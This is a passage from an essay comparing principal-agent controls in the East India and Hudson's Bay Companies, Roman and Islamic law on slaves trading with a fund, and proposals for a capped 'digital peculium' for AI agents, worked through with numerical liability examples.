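The table assumes that *p* is 40 per cent and that the factor's job would bring him £6,000 in future private trade. These figures are invented.

| Penalty if the company catches him | £50 fraud | £2,000 fraud | £10,000 fraud |
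|---|---|---|---|
| Bond of £200 | −£30 | +£1,920 | +£9,920 |
| Double the gain | +£10 | +£400 | +£2,000 |
| Dismissal | −£2,350 | −£400 | +£7,600 |
| All of these | −£2,470 | −£2,080 | −£480 |

The bond deters only the small fraud. Double damages deter none of the frauds, because a factor who repays twice his gain still comes out ahead on average unless the company catches him and collects more than half the time. Dismissal deters both the small fraud and the £2,000 fraud, but a factor who can take £10,000 at once is better off taking it and going home. Only the combined penalties make the largest fraud unprofitable, and by a narrow margin.

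If the factor had no private trade to lose, dismissal would cost him only his salary. At £25 a year for eight years, this would come to £200, the same as the bond. Hejeebu can therefore say that neither the salary nor the bond did much to deter misconduct.

The threat was weakest against men who were about to retire. A 25-year-old factor might expect twenty years of trade, but one who had made his money and booked his passage home had almost nothing left to lose in India. The company could still put pressure on such a man if it held his money. Robert Tottell, a factor who died in the Indies, had paid £350 into the company's cash at Surat, and in 1631 his brother had to petition the directors for £50 of it. Many factors needed the company's help to get their money home, which gave it much larger security than a bond.

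Private trade may also have brought in better recruits. In *Job design and the benefits of private trade* (2004), Casas-Arce and Hejeebu argue that this kind of freedom can strengthen an agent's incentives and keep people of low ability from applying. A good trader would accept £25 a year because he expected to make much more trading for himself, while a poor trader would expect little beyond the £25 and so have little reason to apply. The paper applies the same reasoning to American university teachers, who are free to choose their own research and build a reputation with it.

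This argument leaves open how much the company lost when its servants put their own cargoes first. Those losses may have come with large, unplanned gains. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, used records of 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833 to map the company's routes. They found that captains who broke the rules to seek profits between Asian ports had joined those ports into a single network. A captain who visited an extra port for his own benefit might deliver the company's cargo late but also give the company a new market. The map shows that the ports became connected, but not whether obedient captains would have connected them more slowly or at a lower cost.

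### Contracts on Hudson Bay

The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670 to buy furs in what is now northern Canada, faced a similar delay because its supply ships came once a year. It had stricter rules on private trade. *Covenant Servants* (Stephen 2009) prints an oath that every man at York Fort, one of the company's trading posts, swore on Christmas Eve 1718. Each man promised to trade with the local people only on orders, and to report by name anyone who traded without them. A man who broke the oath would lose the wages the company owed him and pay for any damage.

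A contract of 1776 went further. John Agnew, a surgeon aged about 19, agreed to serve three years at £40 a year and, if he broke any promise, to forfeit his unpaid wages and pay £80 for each breach, on top of damages. If he had drawn no pay by the end of the third year, a breach could have cost him £120 in wages plus the £80, or £200 in all. The East India factors' bond of 1608 was for the same amount, but Agnew's company would already have held £120 of it and could have kept that without suing anyone. The company had less to keep from men who spent their wages at the post or sent them to their families.

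A penalty of this size could deter more on Hudson Bay than in Surat because there was less to gain from private trade. Agnew had no busy port to sell in and no coastal shipping. He could perhaps have traded with the French in earlier decades, but a man who wanted to sell furs in London generally had to smuggle them onto a company ship. The company also valued all its furs and goods in a single unit, the price of a prime beaver skin, as the University of Oxford's *The Hudson's Bay Company* (2019) explains. This made it easier to compare the goods a post had handed out with the furs it sent home.

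The Hudson's Bay Company usually let its servants trap animals for themselves, though it strongly discouraged them from taking beaver and told them to concentrate on marten and other skins. It gave its chief factors, who managed the posts, generous yearly rewards, partly so that they would not need to trade privately. The East India Company, by contrast, had let its factors earn a large part of their income elsewhere.

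Carlos and Nicholas (1990), in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, argue that these measures formed a deliberate strategy, whereas earlier historians had thought that slow communication left chartered companies unable to control their managers. Carlos and Nicholas hold that the Hudson's Bay Company understood this problem and dealt with it through contracts, control systems and a social order at the posts that suited its aims. Stephen describes that order as a household, in which the governor took the place of a father and the men owed him obedience, as servants did in Britain.

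*Managing the Manager* (1993) then tried to measure the result by modelling the company's relationship with its managers, setting the model's values to match the company's records and running simulations. It found that managers could have served themselves at the company's expense, but that the company had them under control. The simulations test whether the rewards and risks were large enough to matter. However, a model matched to the records can't include furs that nobody recorded. It can show that honesty would have been a sensible choice for a manager under certain assumptions, but not how many managers were honest.

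In *Efficient Transactors or Rent-Seeking Monopolists?* (1996), the economic historians S. R. H. Jones and Simon Ville argued that the chartered companies owed their success to monopoly profits rather than efficiency. A company with no legal competitors at home could lose many furs to its own staff and still pay dividends. The company's survival therefore seems to be weak evidence of how well it controlled its managers. The objection applies less to the contracts and pay records, which show that the directors worked hard to control them, whether or not they succeeded.

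### A governor the company could not afford to lose

When the directors heard of private trade, they could choose to overlook it, as they did with George Geyer, governor at Port Nelson. In 1686 the French captured the company's posts on James Bay, and most of its remaining trade then depended on Geyer. Men who had come home told the directors that he had hidden a great quantity of beaver to ship to England for himself. The directors wrote to him about the complaints, but said that they had "overlook't all" and trusted him completely. They gave him gratuities of £100 in 1690, 1691 and 1692.

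Stephen compares this to the advice of William Fleetwood, an early eighteenth-century moralist, who thought a master should hint to a valued servant that he knew about the servant's dishonesty. A light suspicion might make the man work harder, while exposing him would ruin his credit and perhaps harden him. The directors also had no good alternative, because Geyer had been asking to come home since 1687 and dismissal would have given him what he wanted. Harbord's victim of theft, who keeps a dishonest agent because a new one would cost too much, was in much the same position. Geyer finally left in 1693. When he applied for work again in 1697, the directors told him they had no suitable vacancy.

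Ordinary servants could take advantage of a shortage too. In 1705 the governor at Albany, another post, had few useful new men and had to persuade the old ones to stay. All 18 who signed again got at least £24 a year, more than twice the starting wage of most labourers. The company preferred contracts of three to five years partly because a man could bargain only when his contract ended. But the directors kept many of the contracts in London, and several governors complained that they did not know when their men's service ended.

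Burley (1993), in *Work, Discipline, and Conflict in the Hudson's Bay Company, 1770-1870*, doubts that the posts were ever orderly households. The company's journals and letters show that men traded privately, disobeyed orders and acted together to raise wages. Burley points out that British households of the time also had conflicts, so copying them would not have guaranteed obedience. In the company's first century, most of this defiance did it little harm so long as local people kept bringing furs to the posts, but private trade directly reduced its profits.

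Burley may be right, and so may Carlos and Nicholas. Burley writes mostly about labourers and tradesmen and covers a later period, while the model concerns managers. The directors could also have controlled private trade without stopping it, in the sense that the remaining trade cost them less than further supervision would have. The case of Geyer's beaver fits that description fairly well.

### Fortunes in Madras and Bengal

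The East India Company's system failed most clearly when a servant became powerful enough that nobody nearby could check him. Elihu Yale went to Madras in 1672 as a clerk on £10 a year and became president there in 1687. He made a fortune from diamonds, private voyages and secret dealings with local merchants. The company removed him in 1692 and seized his estate while it pursued its claims against him. The wealth he had built up in the company's service gave it something to seize, but he was still very rich when he sailed home in 1699. Later writers have usually put his fortune at well over £100,000, while his official salary was at most a few hundred pounds a year.

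The sums in Bengal were much larger. In 1757 the company's army, under Robert Clive, defeated the nawab, the ruler of Bengal, at Plassey and replaced him with a man it had chosen. Clive received about £234,000 from the new nawab. A House of Commons committee later counted presents worth about £2.2 million to the company's servants and officers in Bengal between 1757 and 1765, more than 80 times what the company had sought from Blake. No bond could have covered that much, and dismissal was little threat to a man who could collect enough in one year to live on for life.

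UCL's *The East India Company at Home, 1757-1857* summarises the historian P. J. Marshall's finding that company servants grew rich from bribes and private contracts for goods as well as presents, helped by the lack of regulation outside the main cities. The Mughal emperor had exempted the company's own exports and imports from duties in Bengal, and its servants, who were permitted to trade within India, claimed the same exemption for their private trade in salt, tobacco and betel nut. In 1763 the nawab Mir Qasim abolished the duties for everyone so that Bengali merchants could compete. The company's council in Calcutta objected, and he lost his throne in the war that followed.

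The people of Bengal bore most of the harm. Local merchants had to pay duties that their English rivals avoided, or give up the trade. The nawab's treasury lost the duties and paid for the presents, and much of its money came from taxes on farmers. Weavers complained that the agents of company servants forced them to accept low prices and had them beaten if they sold to anyone else. One of the best-known accounts comes from William Bolts, a former company servant who had made a fortune in Bengal and was fighting the company in London, so he had reason to exaggerate. But Mir Qasim had made similar complaints years earlier. In 1769 and 1770 a famine killed millions of people in Bengal. It began when the rains failed, but the company went on collecting most of the land tax, and contemporaries accused some of its servants of profiting from the rice trade.

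The contracts did not protect people outside the company, because the promises in them were made only to the company. A factor who bought cloth honestly for his employer but bullied the weavers who made it had kept his covenant. Private trade could make things worse for outsiders, because it gave a servant a reason to stay loyal to the company by letting him profit from people who had no say in the arrangement.

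Few of them could complain in London, but Gregore Cojamaul, an Armenian merchant who had lived in Bengal, petitioned the House of Commons for himself and others. The *Report from the Select Committee* of 1773 mentions that the committee dealt with his petition in a separate report. Parliament tightened its control over the company in 1784. *Corruption and Malfeasance as a Catalyst for East India Company State-building, 1784-1858* argues that the company then acted against some offenders even when this cost more than it could recover, which suggests that its reasons were political as well as commercial. Despite their prejudices, the directors were also willing to use Indian witnesses against English officials when the testimony helped the company's case.

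## Withdrawing authority and telling those who relied on it

In 1665 the East India Company sent George Foxcroft to Madras to replace its agent there, Sir Edward Winter, because the directors suspected Winter's dealings. That September Winter accused Foxcroft of treasonable talk, locked him up and took charge again. He held the fort until August 1668, when he surrendered it to commissioners acting for the company.

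A principal withdrawing authority had to make the decision, stop the agent from acting, and tell the people who dealt with him. The directors had made their decision before Foxcroft sailed, but they needed three more years to stop Winter. Meanwhile, a cloth merchant in Madras could not easily find out which of the two men could bind the company. Roman and Muslim jurists faced the same problem on a smaller scale and disagreed about who should bear the loss when a supplier hadn't heard that an agent's authority had been withdrawn.

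### Taking back a slave's fund

A Roman master could easily take away a slave's peculium. Paul held that property left the peculium as soon as the master showed that he no longer wanted it there, even if the slave still had it. This mattered to creditors because, as *The Slave as Man (cont.). Commercial Relations. Peculium (cont.). Liabilities* (2010) explains, they could not bring an action on the peculium if there was none.

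A master who expected a lawsuit therefore had a good reason to take the fund away first, so the praetor made the judge count whatever the master had removed by fraud. In Scott's translation, Ulpian defines fraud broadly. It included taking the fund away or moving property elsewhere because the master thought someone was about to sue, and letting the slave muddle the fund's affairs in a way that harmed creditors. But a master who used the fund to pay another of the slave's creditors had done nothing wrong, because a creditor was entitled to act quickly to get paid before the others.

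Suppose the fund in the oil shop holds 3,000 sesterces in cash and 4,000 in stock. The slave owes a supplier 6,000 and owes his master nothing. If the master takes the cash to keep it from the supplier, the judge still values the fund at 7,000 and the supplier collects the whole debt. If the master uses the cash to pay a potter, the fund is worth only 4,000 and the supplier is 2,000 short. The supplier is also 2,000 short if the master took the cash without meaning to harm anyone, so the supplier has to prove what the master intended.

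Paul set some limits on this rule. A master who had already made good the missing value to one creditor did not have to pay it again to the next. The master also owed nothing under the rule if the slave owed him as much as he had taken, presumably because he could have deducted that sum anyway. A son's creditors were safer than a slave's, since they could still sue the son himself after his father had taken the fund away.

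### One year to sue

While a slave belonged to his master, creditors could bring the action on the peculium at any time. After the slave died, or the master sold or freed him, they had one year. Ulpian explained that a year's extension was enough because the peculium ended when the slave died or was sold. A comment by Paul shows that fraud only added to what creditors could claim during that year, although Scott's translation of the edict reads as if they had to prove fraud to sue at all.

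The year began when the creditor could first have sued. Suppose a debt was payable only if a certain ship arrived. If the master freed the slave in March and the ship came in October, the creditor had until the following October. If an enemy had captured the slave, the year did not run while he might still return. Labeo let a creditor sue a father again if he had lost the first suit because he wrongly believed the son was dead and more than a year seemed to have passed, and then discovered that the son was alive.

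A dead slave's fund could keep changing in value during the year. Pomponius added new crops, young animals and the children of enslaved women to it, and subtracted animals that had died.

If the master sold the slave, the creditor could sue either the seller or the buyer, and then sue the other for any remainder. Suppose the slave owed 1,000, the seller kept the slave's old fund of 400, and the buyer gave him a new fund of 900. The creditor could collect 900 from the buyer and the last 100 from the seller. If he let the year for suing the seller pass, he could still sue the buyer but would lose the 100. The buyer might never have heard of the debt, so he had good reason to ask about the slave's creditors before buying.

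A will that freed a slave and left him his fund also raised the question of who owed the fund's creditors. Ulpian thought that they could not use this action against the freed slave. Caecilius, another jurist, held that the heir owed them the money even though he had handed the fund over. Pegasus wanted the freed slave to give the heir security before receiving the fund, because the creditors would claim payment from the heir.

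The one-year limit applied only to claims capped at the value of the fund. Creditors could sue at any time for what a slave had spent for his master's benefit, or on a contract made by an appointed manager. A grain seller who had waited two years could still recover the price of grain that the master's household had eaten.

### Customers who had not heard

Customers might not know that an owner had dismissed a shop manager, so the owner had to put up a notice like the ones that limited a manager's appointment. Contracts made before the notice went up still bound the owner in full. According to *D14 Scott*, Labeo also treated a slave whom a shopkeeper had sent far away to buy goods as a manager. A notice at the shop would not have reached that slave's suppliers, so the owner had to warn them some other way.

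An owner's death did not close the business either. Ulpian thought it fair that anyone who dealt with the manager before an heir took over the estate, unaware of the death, should be able to sue in full. Pomponius protected even people who knew the owner was dead, because he thought they had done nothing wrong by dealing with a manager who was still running the business. Paul applied the rule even when the heir was a small child, for the sake of ordinary commerce. Ulpian said the child's guardians should have removed the manager if they did not want him.

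This helped customers only if the estate could pay. In a case Scaevola discussed, a freedman called Octavius Terminalis ran a bank for his patron. Terminalis wrote to a depositor that the depositor had 1,000 denarii in the bank, which Terminalis would have to pay by 30 April. The patron died without an heir and his property was sold. Scaevola held that the depositor could not sue Terminalis, because he had written the letter only as part of his job.

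Customers who owed money faced a different risk, because they might pay a slave who no longer had authority to collect it. A customer who paid 500 sesterces to a steward whom the master had freed the day before had strictly paid the wrong man. Gaius reported that most jurists nevertheless treated the debt as settled if the customer had not known. Ulpian refused this protection to a debtor who paid a slave in bad faith. The master therefore bore the risk until his customers heard the news, which was reasonable because he could tell them.

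### Withdrawal in the market

Muslim jurists disagreed about whether a master who withdrew his slave's permission to trade had to make this public. *İzin*, an article on permission in the Turkish encyclopedia İslam Ansiklopedisi, says that he had to make it known, especially to the traders in the market. The dominant Maliki view was that the public authorities had to know as well. Akyüz and Hacak report that Shafi'i jurists required no announcement, and they attribute this to the school's view that the slave was his master's delegate.

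The Hanafi rule fits the school's view that the slave traded for himself, with his earnings and person as security for his suppliers. If his master could privately withdraw his permission to trade, a supplier who sold to him the next day would lose that security without any chance to protect himself. Al-Marghinani, a twelfth-century Hanafi jurist, gave much the same reason. He required most of the traders in the slave's market to know of the withdrawal, so announcing it in front of one or two people was not enough. But if only the slave had known of the permission, the master could withdraw it by telling him alone.

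For the Shafi'is, a delegate's authority ended when the master withdrew it. Suppose that on Monday a master privately forbade his slave to trade, and on Tuesday a merchant who didn't know this sold the slave grain on credit for 500 dirhams. Under the Hanafi rule, the permission was still in force, and the merchant could claim the 500 dirhams from the slave's earnings or, if necessary, from the proceeds of selling him. The merchant had no claim on the goods the master had entrusted to the slave under the Shafi'i rule, because the permission had ended on Monday.

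According to İslam Ansiklopedisi, the Malikis too saw the slave as being in the position of an agent, yet they wanted withdrawal to be public. This may be because they held that permission was general, and a slave who could trade in anything might have dealt with the whole market.

Akyüz and Hacak compare these announcements to the registers in which modern companies record their founding and liquidation. The comparison works better for withdrawal than for permission, since a master could permit trade tacitly. Unlike a register, an announcement did not last, so a trader who arrived the next day had to rely on someone to repeat it.

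### When authority ended by itself

Some events ended a slave's permission to trade without any decision by the master. The slave's peculium generally survived them, because it was a set of assets and did not depend on the master's continuing consent in the way the permission did.

| Event | Roman peculium | Islamic permission to trade |
|---|---|---|
| Master dies | Creditors can sue his heirs | Ends |
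| Master becomes insane | A fund he had already granted continues | Ends |
| Slave becomes insane | The fund continues | Ends |
| Master sells the slave | Creditors can sue the seller for a year, or the buyer | Ends |
| Slave runs away | Free administration ends | Ends for Hanafis, continues for Shafi'is and Hanbalis |

The permission also ended if the master or slave renounced his faith and fled to enemy territory. A child whose father had permitted him to trade lost the permission when the father died. But if a judge had given the permission, it survived the judge's death, presumably because he had acted in his official capacity.

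The Hanafi rule that a slave lost his authority when he ran away is harder to explain. Hanafis took the flight as a sign that the master no longer consented, while Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists treated the slave like any other agent, who keeps his authority until his principal dismisses him. Hanafi masters did have more to lose than masters under the other two schools, because creditors could have the slave sold if he was caught. But a supplier in another town who didn't know the slave had run away lacked the protection he would have had if the master had secretly withdrawn the authority. İslam Ansiklopedisi mentions public knowledge only for withdrawals that the master chose. A master who changed his mind could tell the market, but a dead or insane one could not, and one whose slave had fled might not know which market to tell.

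### Death and recall across the sea

An agent abroad might go on trading for months after his principal had died or dismissed him. Gaius held that a man who carried out a commission, unaware that the person who gave it had died, could still recover his costs. Al-Marghinani described a similar rule for the qirad, under which anything a dismissed agent bought or sold before he heard of his dismissal was valid. Once he knew, he could still sell his remaining goods to return the investor's capital in money, but he could not buy anything else with the proceeds.

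Without such rules, long-distance trade would have been riskier for everyone who dealt with an agent. A man in Palermo who bought flax from a friend acting for a Cairo merchant could not know whether the merchant had dismissed the friend five weeks earlier. If a dismissal took effect on the day the merchant wrote it, the buyer would have had to pay less or insist on seeing recent letters.

When the principal died, English law was harsher on suppliers than Roman law, which let a shop's supplier sue the heir. In *Smout v. Ilbery* (1842), a man had left for China in May 1839 and died that October. His wife kept buying meat from a butcher on his credit for the five months before the news reached England in March 1840. The court held that she did not have to pay for that meat, because she had honestly believed he was alive. Under an earlier decision his estate did not have to pay either, so the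 butcher bore the loss.

If a principal sent a recall letter only to the agent, the agent could hide it and keep trading without anyone else in the port knowing. Principals therefore tried to tell other people too. Yaqub ibn Allan used the power of attorney he sent from Old Cairo to Tunisia to warn his agent's debtors as well as the agent. The East India Company could send a successor with his own commission, as it did with Foxcroft, but he could enforce it only if the men at the fort obeyed him. Factors had good reason to fear dismissal, but it could not take effect until the ship carrying the order arrived.

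### How much an agent could commit before he was stopped

A simple calculation shows what these delays could cost:

exposure = amount committed per month × (months to detect trouble + months to give notice)

Suppose an agent commits his principal to 100 a month, and letters between them take seven months. If an honest colleague writes home on the day the trouble starts, the principal learns of it seven months later, and his order to stop takes another seven to arrive. By then the agent has committed 100 × (7 + 7) = 1,400. The table compares this with other cases, all at 100 a month.

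| Case | Months to detect | Months to give notice | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop that the master inspects monthly, at worst | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Old Cairo and Palermo, with a 50-day voyage each way | 1.7 | 1.7 | about 330 |
| Seven months away, and the principal stops trading for reasons at home | 0 | 7 | 700 |
| Seven months away, and a colleague reports at once | 7 | 7 | 1,400 |
| Seven months away, with yearly accounts as the only check, at worst | 19 | 7 | 2,600 |
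| The same, and the agent hides his recall from suppliers for six months | 19 | 13 | 3,200 |

The result is the total of the commitments the principal may have to honour. His loss could be smaller, because he may receive useful goods in return. It could also be larger, because the formula assumes a steady rate, and an agent who expects a recall can borrow as much in his last month as in the whole year before. The agent might also refuse to go. Winter held Madras for 35 months after imprisoning his successor, which would have added 3,500 at 100 a month.

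A principal could reduce his exposure without faster ships. If he let the agent commit only 50 a month, the 1,400 would fall to 700. He could also make the authority lapse after twelve months, which would limit the agent's commitments to 1,200 even if no letter ever reached him, provided that suppliers knew the end date. A commenda for a single voyage similarly ended with the voyage. Faster notice, such as cancelling an AI agent's credentials, shortens only one of the two delays.

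Giving someone near the agent the power to dismiss him would have been the most effective change. If that person needed one month to notice the trouble and another to tell others, the exposure would be only 200. The East India Company relied on its senior men in Asia for this, but they were as far from London as the factors they supervised, and Winter had been one of these senior men.

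## Proposals to give AI agents a fund like the peculium

A principal who can't stop an agent in time can still limit his loss if outsiders can claim only against a fixed fund. Since 2008 several writers have proposed giving AI agents such a fund, usually modeled on the Roman peculium. Some want it to cap the liability of the deployer, the person or company that puts the agent to work. Others mainly want to make sure there is some money to claim.

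### A public register of funds

Andrew Katz, a technology lawyer, described an early version of this proposal in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), an article for the Society for Computers and Law. He was thinking of programs that traded shares or placed last-second bids on eBay. If a programming error made one pay far too much, a court could make the owner honour the price, or decide that the seller should have noticed something was wrong.

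Katz proposed a voluntary register of agents. The owner of an unregistered agent would be strictly liable for whatever it did, while the owner of a registered agent would set up a ring-fenced fund. People who dealt with the registered agent could claim up to the amount in the fund and would bear any further loss. The cap would not apply to fraud, or to dangerous goods that killed or injured someone. At first the owner would deposit the whole sum with an insurer or a bank. Once the insurer knew how risky the agent was, it could replace part of the deposit with a guarantee, for a yearly fee.

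The register would list the owner, the size of the fund and any claims that might still arise from earlier deals. Suppose an agent with a fund of $10,000 has agreed to a purchase that could cost it at most $6,000. The next seller would see that only $4,000 was free. The $6,000 would become available again when both sides said they were satisfied, or when the time for suing had passed. Roman suppliers had no such register to consult. Katz thought keeping the list of possible claims up to date would be the hardest part.

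He also wrote that slaves carried out most Roman trade, which the evidence can't establish, but his scheme doesn't depend on that claim.

### The digital peculium

The legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo gave the idea its usual name, the digital peculium, and discussed it in his 2013 book *The Laws of Robots*. As with the Roman peculium, the owner would put money into the fund. People who had contracts with the robot could claim money from it, but would bear any losses it didn't cover.

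Izumo (2018), in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, compared the peculium with possible rules for an autonomous taxi. Izumo thought it too early to make robots legal persons, and saw two advantages in giving them a fund like the peculium. A robot could have the fund without being a legal person, and legislators could add the Roman rules that protected masters and creditors to existing law without disrupting it. Izumo called the fund a "chrysalis" institution, suitable until robots become fully autonomous.

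A self-driving taxi is a hard test because it deals with passengers and garages but can also run over a pedestrian. Under the Roman rules, an unpaid garage could claim up to the value of the fund and would lose anything it was owed beyond that. The pedestrian's claim would need a separate rule, as claims for a slave's wrongdoing did in Rome.

Heine and Quintavalla (2024), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, point out that the action on the peculium was only one of six actions against a master, three of which did not cap his liability. They suggest fixing in advance how much an AI's contracts can cost its owner, and using liability insurance for harm outside contracts. The owner would therefore supply the fund. The AI's contract partners could claim from it but would bear any loss beyond it, and an insurer would pay people whom the AI injured.

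They would also keep versions of the other Roman actions. If an employee and an AI worked so closely that nobody could tell which made a mistake, an owner who profited from their work would have to pay, and could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An owner would also be fully liable for the tasks he assigned to an AI. The manufacturer or programmer might bear losses from anything the AI did beyond those tasks.

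Their use of the action for distribution is less convincing. They would apply it to pricing programs that learn to collude, by collecting money from all the owners and dividing it among the victims. The Roman action divided one slave's trading stock among people who had given him credit, which has little to do with customers whom several sellers have overcharged. But the condition that the master knew of the trade could matter a good deal for AI, because a deployer who receives a log of every sale can hardly claim he didn't know of the trade.

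Most historians think the praetor introduced full liability before capped liability, but Luuk de Ligt has argued for the reverse order. Heine and Quintavalla accept that the evidence can't settle this, and conclude from the debate that legislators could start with either. A cap would let owners experiment without risking bankruptcy, while full liability would protect the people they dealt with. Heine and Quintavalla prefer several rules from which those concerned could usually choose. This could work for an owner and a supplier, who can agree on a rule beforehand, but not for a pedestrian hit by the taxi.

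Drawing on Islamic law, Akyüz and Hacak liken an AI to the authorised slave. They think it lacks the human qualities that a bearer of duties needs, so the rules for slaves fit it better than the rules for free people, but they warn that the slave had a will of his own, which limits the comparison. They don't design a fund. If a legislature copied the Hanafi rule, the deployer would supply the capital, and trade creditors could claim that capital, the agent's earnings and the agent itself. Creditors would have little hope of recovering any remaining debt. The right to have the agent sold would be worth something if the agent were a robot taxi, but if it were only software, few people would pay much for a copy that the deployer could go on using.

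Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, compare a digital peculium to an escrow account, in which a third party holds money until it is clear who should have it. The agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover damage it might cause, so presumably both its contract partners and people it injured could claim. Leibo and colleagues don't work out who would pay for losses above the amount covered.

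Leibo and colleagues worry more about agents without an owner. An agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers could keep running for years after its owner died and then cause harm. They compare it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim, and could likewise seize the agent's money and cancel its registration. Claimants could then recover only what was in the fund, since nobody would be left to pay the rest.

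### One fund and two claims

Suppose a firm lets an AI agent buy and sell electric heaters with a fund of $10,000. The agent breaks a contract with a supplier, who loses $8,000. It also sells a heater that the maker has recalled, and the heater burns a visitor in the buyer's home. The visitor's loss is $50,000. The table covers the case where the firm would owe both sums without a cap.

| Rule | Supplier receives | Visitor receives | Firm pays | Insurer pays | Unpaid |
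|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cap, supplier claims first | $8,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $48,000 |
| Plain cap, visitor claims first | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $48,000 |
| Plain cap, proportional division | $1,379 | $8,621 | $10,000 | $0 | $48,000 |
| Cap on contracts, compulsory insurance for injuries | $8,000 | $50,000 | $8,000 and the premium | $50,000 | $0 |
| Full liability, firm can pay | $8,000 | $50,000 | $58,000 | $0 | $0 |
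| Full liability, firm has only $25,000 in all | $3,448 | $21,552 | $25,000 | $0 | $33,000 |

The supplier's claim is smaller than the fund, so the cap hurts him only when he has to compete with the visitor for the money. The visitor loses most of her compensation under any version of the plain cap. Insurance solves this only if the policy is large enough. With a $30,000 policy limit, she could still be $20,000 short.

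Under Katz's scheme, the firm would have to pay the visitor in full, because a faulty heater is a dangerous product. It is less clear how he would have treated a stranger who lost money but was not hurt, such as a rival shop that the agent falsely accused of selling recalled heaters.

Full liability gives both claimants the best result if the firm is rich. If the firm has only $25,000, insurance is much better for them. This is a reason to require insurance whether or not liability is capped.

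### Small funds and large gambles

A plain cap gives a deployer a reason to keep the fund small and let the agent take risks. If a deal gains *G* with probability *p* and otherwise loses *L*, a deployer with a fund of *F* can expect on average

*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × (the smaller of *L* and *F*)

Suppose the deal has an even chance of gaining $30,000 or losing $40,000. Without a cap on his losses, the deployer loses $5,000 on average and should refuse it. If his losses are capped at a fund of $10,000, he gains $10,000 on average, because the agent's creditors bear the other $30,000 if the deal fails. He would have a reason to refuse only if the fund exceeded $30,000. The travelling agent in a one-sided commenda could gamble with an investor's capital for much the same reason.

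Katz would respond by letting sellers see the fund. A seller who saw that only $4,000 was free could ask for cash or charge more. This protects a careful seller, but not someone who has no dealings with the agent.

A legislature could also set a minimum. *Decentralized Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (2024) proposes a limited legal status for highly autonomous systems, with compulsory insurance and frequent audits for high-risk agents, such as those in healthcare. For minimal-risk agents, the operator would remain liable and insurance would be optional. An insurer that might have to pay claims has good reason to check how the agent works. But agents may be hard to sort into these classes, because the same program could order both stationery and industrial chemicals.

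### What a company already does

A firm that wants to risk only $10,000 can set up a subsidiary with that much capital and let it run the agent. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) accepts that companies could be created for AI systems if necessary, as long as any limit on liability is open and follows the rules for other companies. Courts can set aside a company's limited liability if its owners have used the company to commit fraud.

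Chesterman is more worried about making the AI itself a legal person, an idea the European Parliament raised in 2017. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. A compulsory fund answers part of this objection because there would be money to pay a claim, but the manufacturer could still point to the fund when the damage exceeded it.

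Katz thought his fund would be much simpler than a company. It would have one owner and no shareholders, and it would need no accounting rules because the owner would treat the agent's income and spending as his own. That simplicity would help a firm with thousands of agents. But some of the rules he wanted to drop help creditors find out what a company is worth. The best argument for his scheme is probably the register, which would show claims as they arose, whereas a company's published accounts may be many months old.

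Chesterman would prefer to strengthen existing liability and require financial security for possible harm. The $10,000 would then be a minimum rather than a maximum. The supplier and the visitor could collect it and still pursue the firm for the other $48,000.

### Strangers and copies

The Shafi'i argument that people who traded with a slave had accepted the risk could also justify capping what a deployer owes a supplier who has read the register, but not what the deployer owes the visitor with burns, who has never heard of the agent. Insurance and Katz's exception for dangerous goods both take her case outside the cap.

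Katz also wondered whether someone harmed by a robot might have the right to take ownership of it, as a Roman harmed by a slave could receive the slave. A robot worth $30,000 would be real compensation, though it would not fully cover a $50,000 injury.

Another problem is that if the agent can be copied, the firm could shut down its heater agent after the judgment and start an identical one with a new fund. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which takes over a failed business and leaves the old debts behind. An agent might escape a bad record by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, whereas people can't easily change their bodies or their families.

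Leibo and colleagues suggest several remedies. Registrars could link each agent to its operator and put any new agent from a sanctioned operator on probation. Companies that supply the underlying models could refuse to serve agents on a list of offenders. Other agents could refuse to deal with those offenders, or face sanctions themselves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that ties every agent to an identified legal person. A seller's software could confirm at the time of the deal that such a person exists, without learning who it is.

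These measures would help claimants find the deployer if a court could obtain the name. Claimants still could not recover the missing $48,000 if the law capped the debt separately for each agent. To let them recover it, the law would have to carry the unpaid debt over to the deployer's next agent. It would also have to stop a firm from dividing one business among ten agents with $1,000 each, because the supplier who lost $8,000 could then recover only $1,000.

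### The comparison with slavery

Chesterman names Katz and Pagallo as writers who drew on the history of slavery. He agrees that a legislature could create such a fund today, but thinks long-discarded slave law is not the strongest argument for doing so. His objection is good against anyone who treats Rome as a precedent, but weaker against Heine and Quintavalla, who use Roman law as a source of ideas and deny that it is a blueprint. Whether a capped fund is a good idea depends on who would pay for the losses, and the heater case can be worked out without referring to Rome.

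If we do use Roman law, it does not clearly favour a cap on the deployer's liability. *Operational Agency* (2026) reads it as matching the master's liability to what he had authorised. A firm that puts an agent in charge of selling heaters closely resembles an owner who appointed a shop manager, and that owner's liability was not capped. The peculium is a closer match for an agent with a general budget and broad discretion, whose deployer has neither ordered the deal nor appointed it to that kind of business.

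Chesterman objects to the comparison itself on moral grounds, warning that equating AI with oppressed people can trivialise the achievement of human rights and hide the difference between a being that feels and a machine that imitates feeling. Katz's article partly supports this worry. He wrote that asking what punishments early Roman slaves faced was as meaningless as asking how to punish a television for showing bad programmes, because the owner of either could do as he liked. He was describing how the law saw slaves, and elsewhere he called it chilling that slaves had still needed protection from their masters in the 1960s. But a reader who thinks only about debts and funds can easily forget that slaves felt pain when they were punished.

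*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises nearly the opposite concern. It argues that slavery confused the law in Rome and early America because slaves took on more and more business while the law gave them no formal duties. Treating future AI systems as objects could bring back this confusion and reopen old disputes about who counts as a person. This would matter most if some AI systems had interests of their own. For current agents, the more immediate danger is that a deployer will describe its agents as independent to avoid paying.

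### Agency law without a fund

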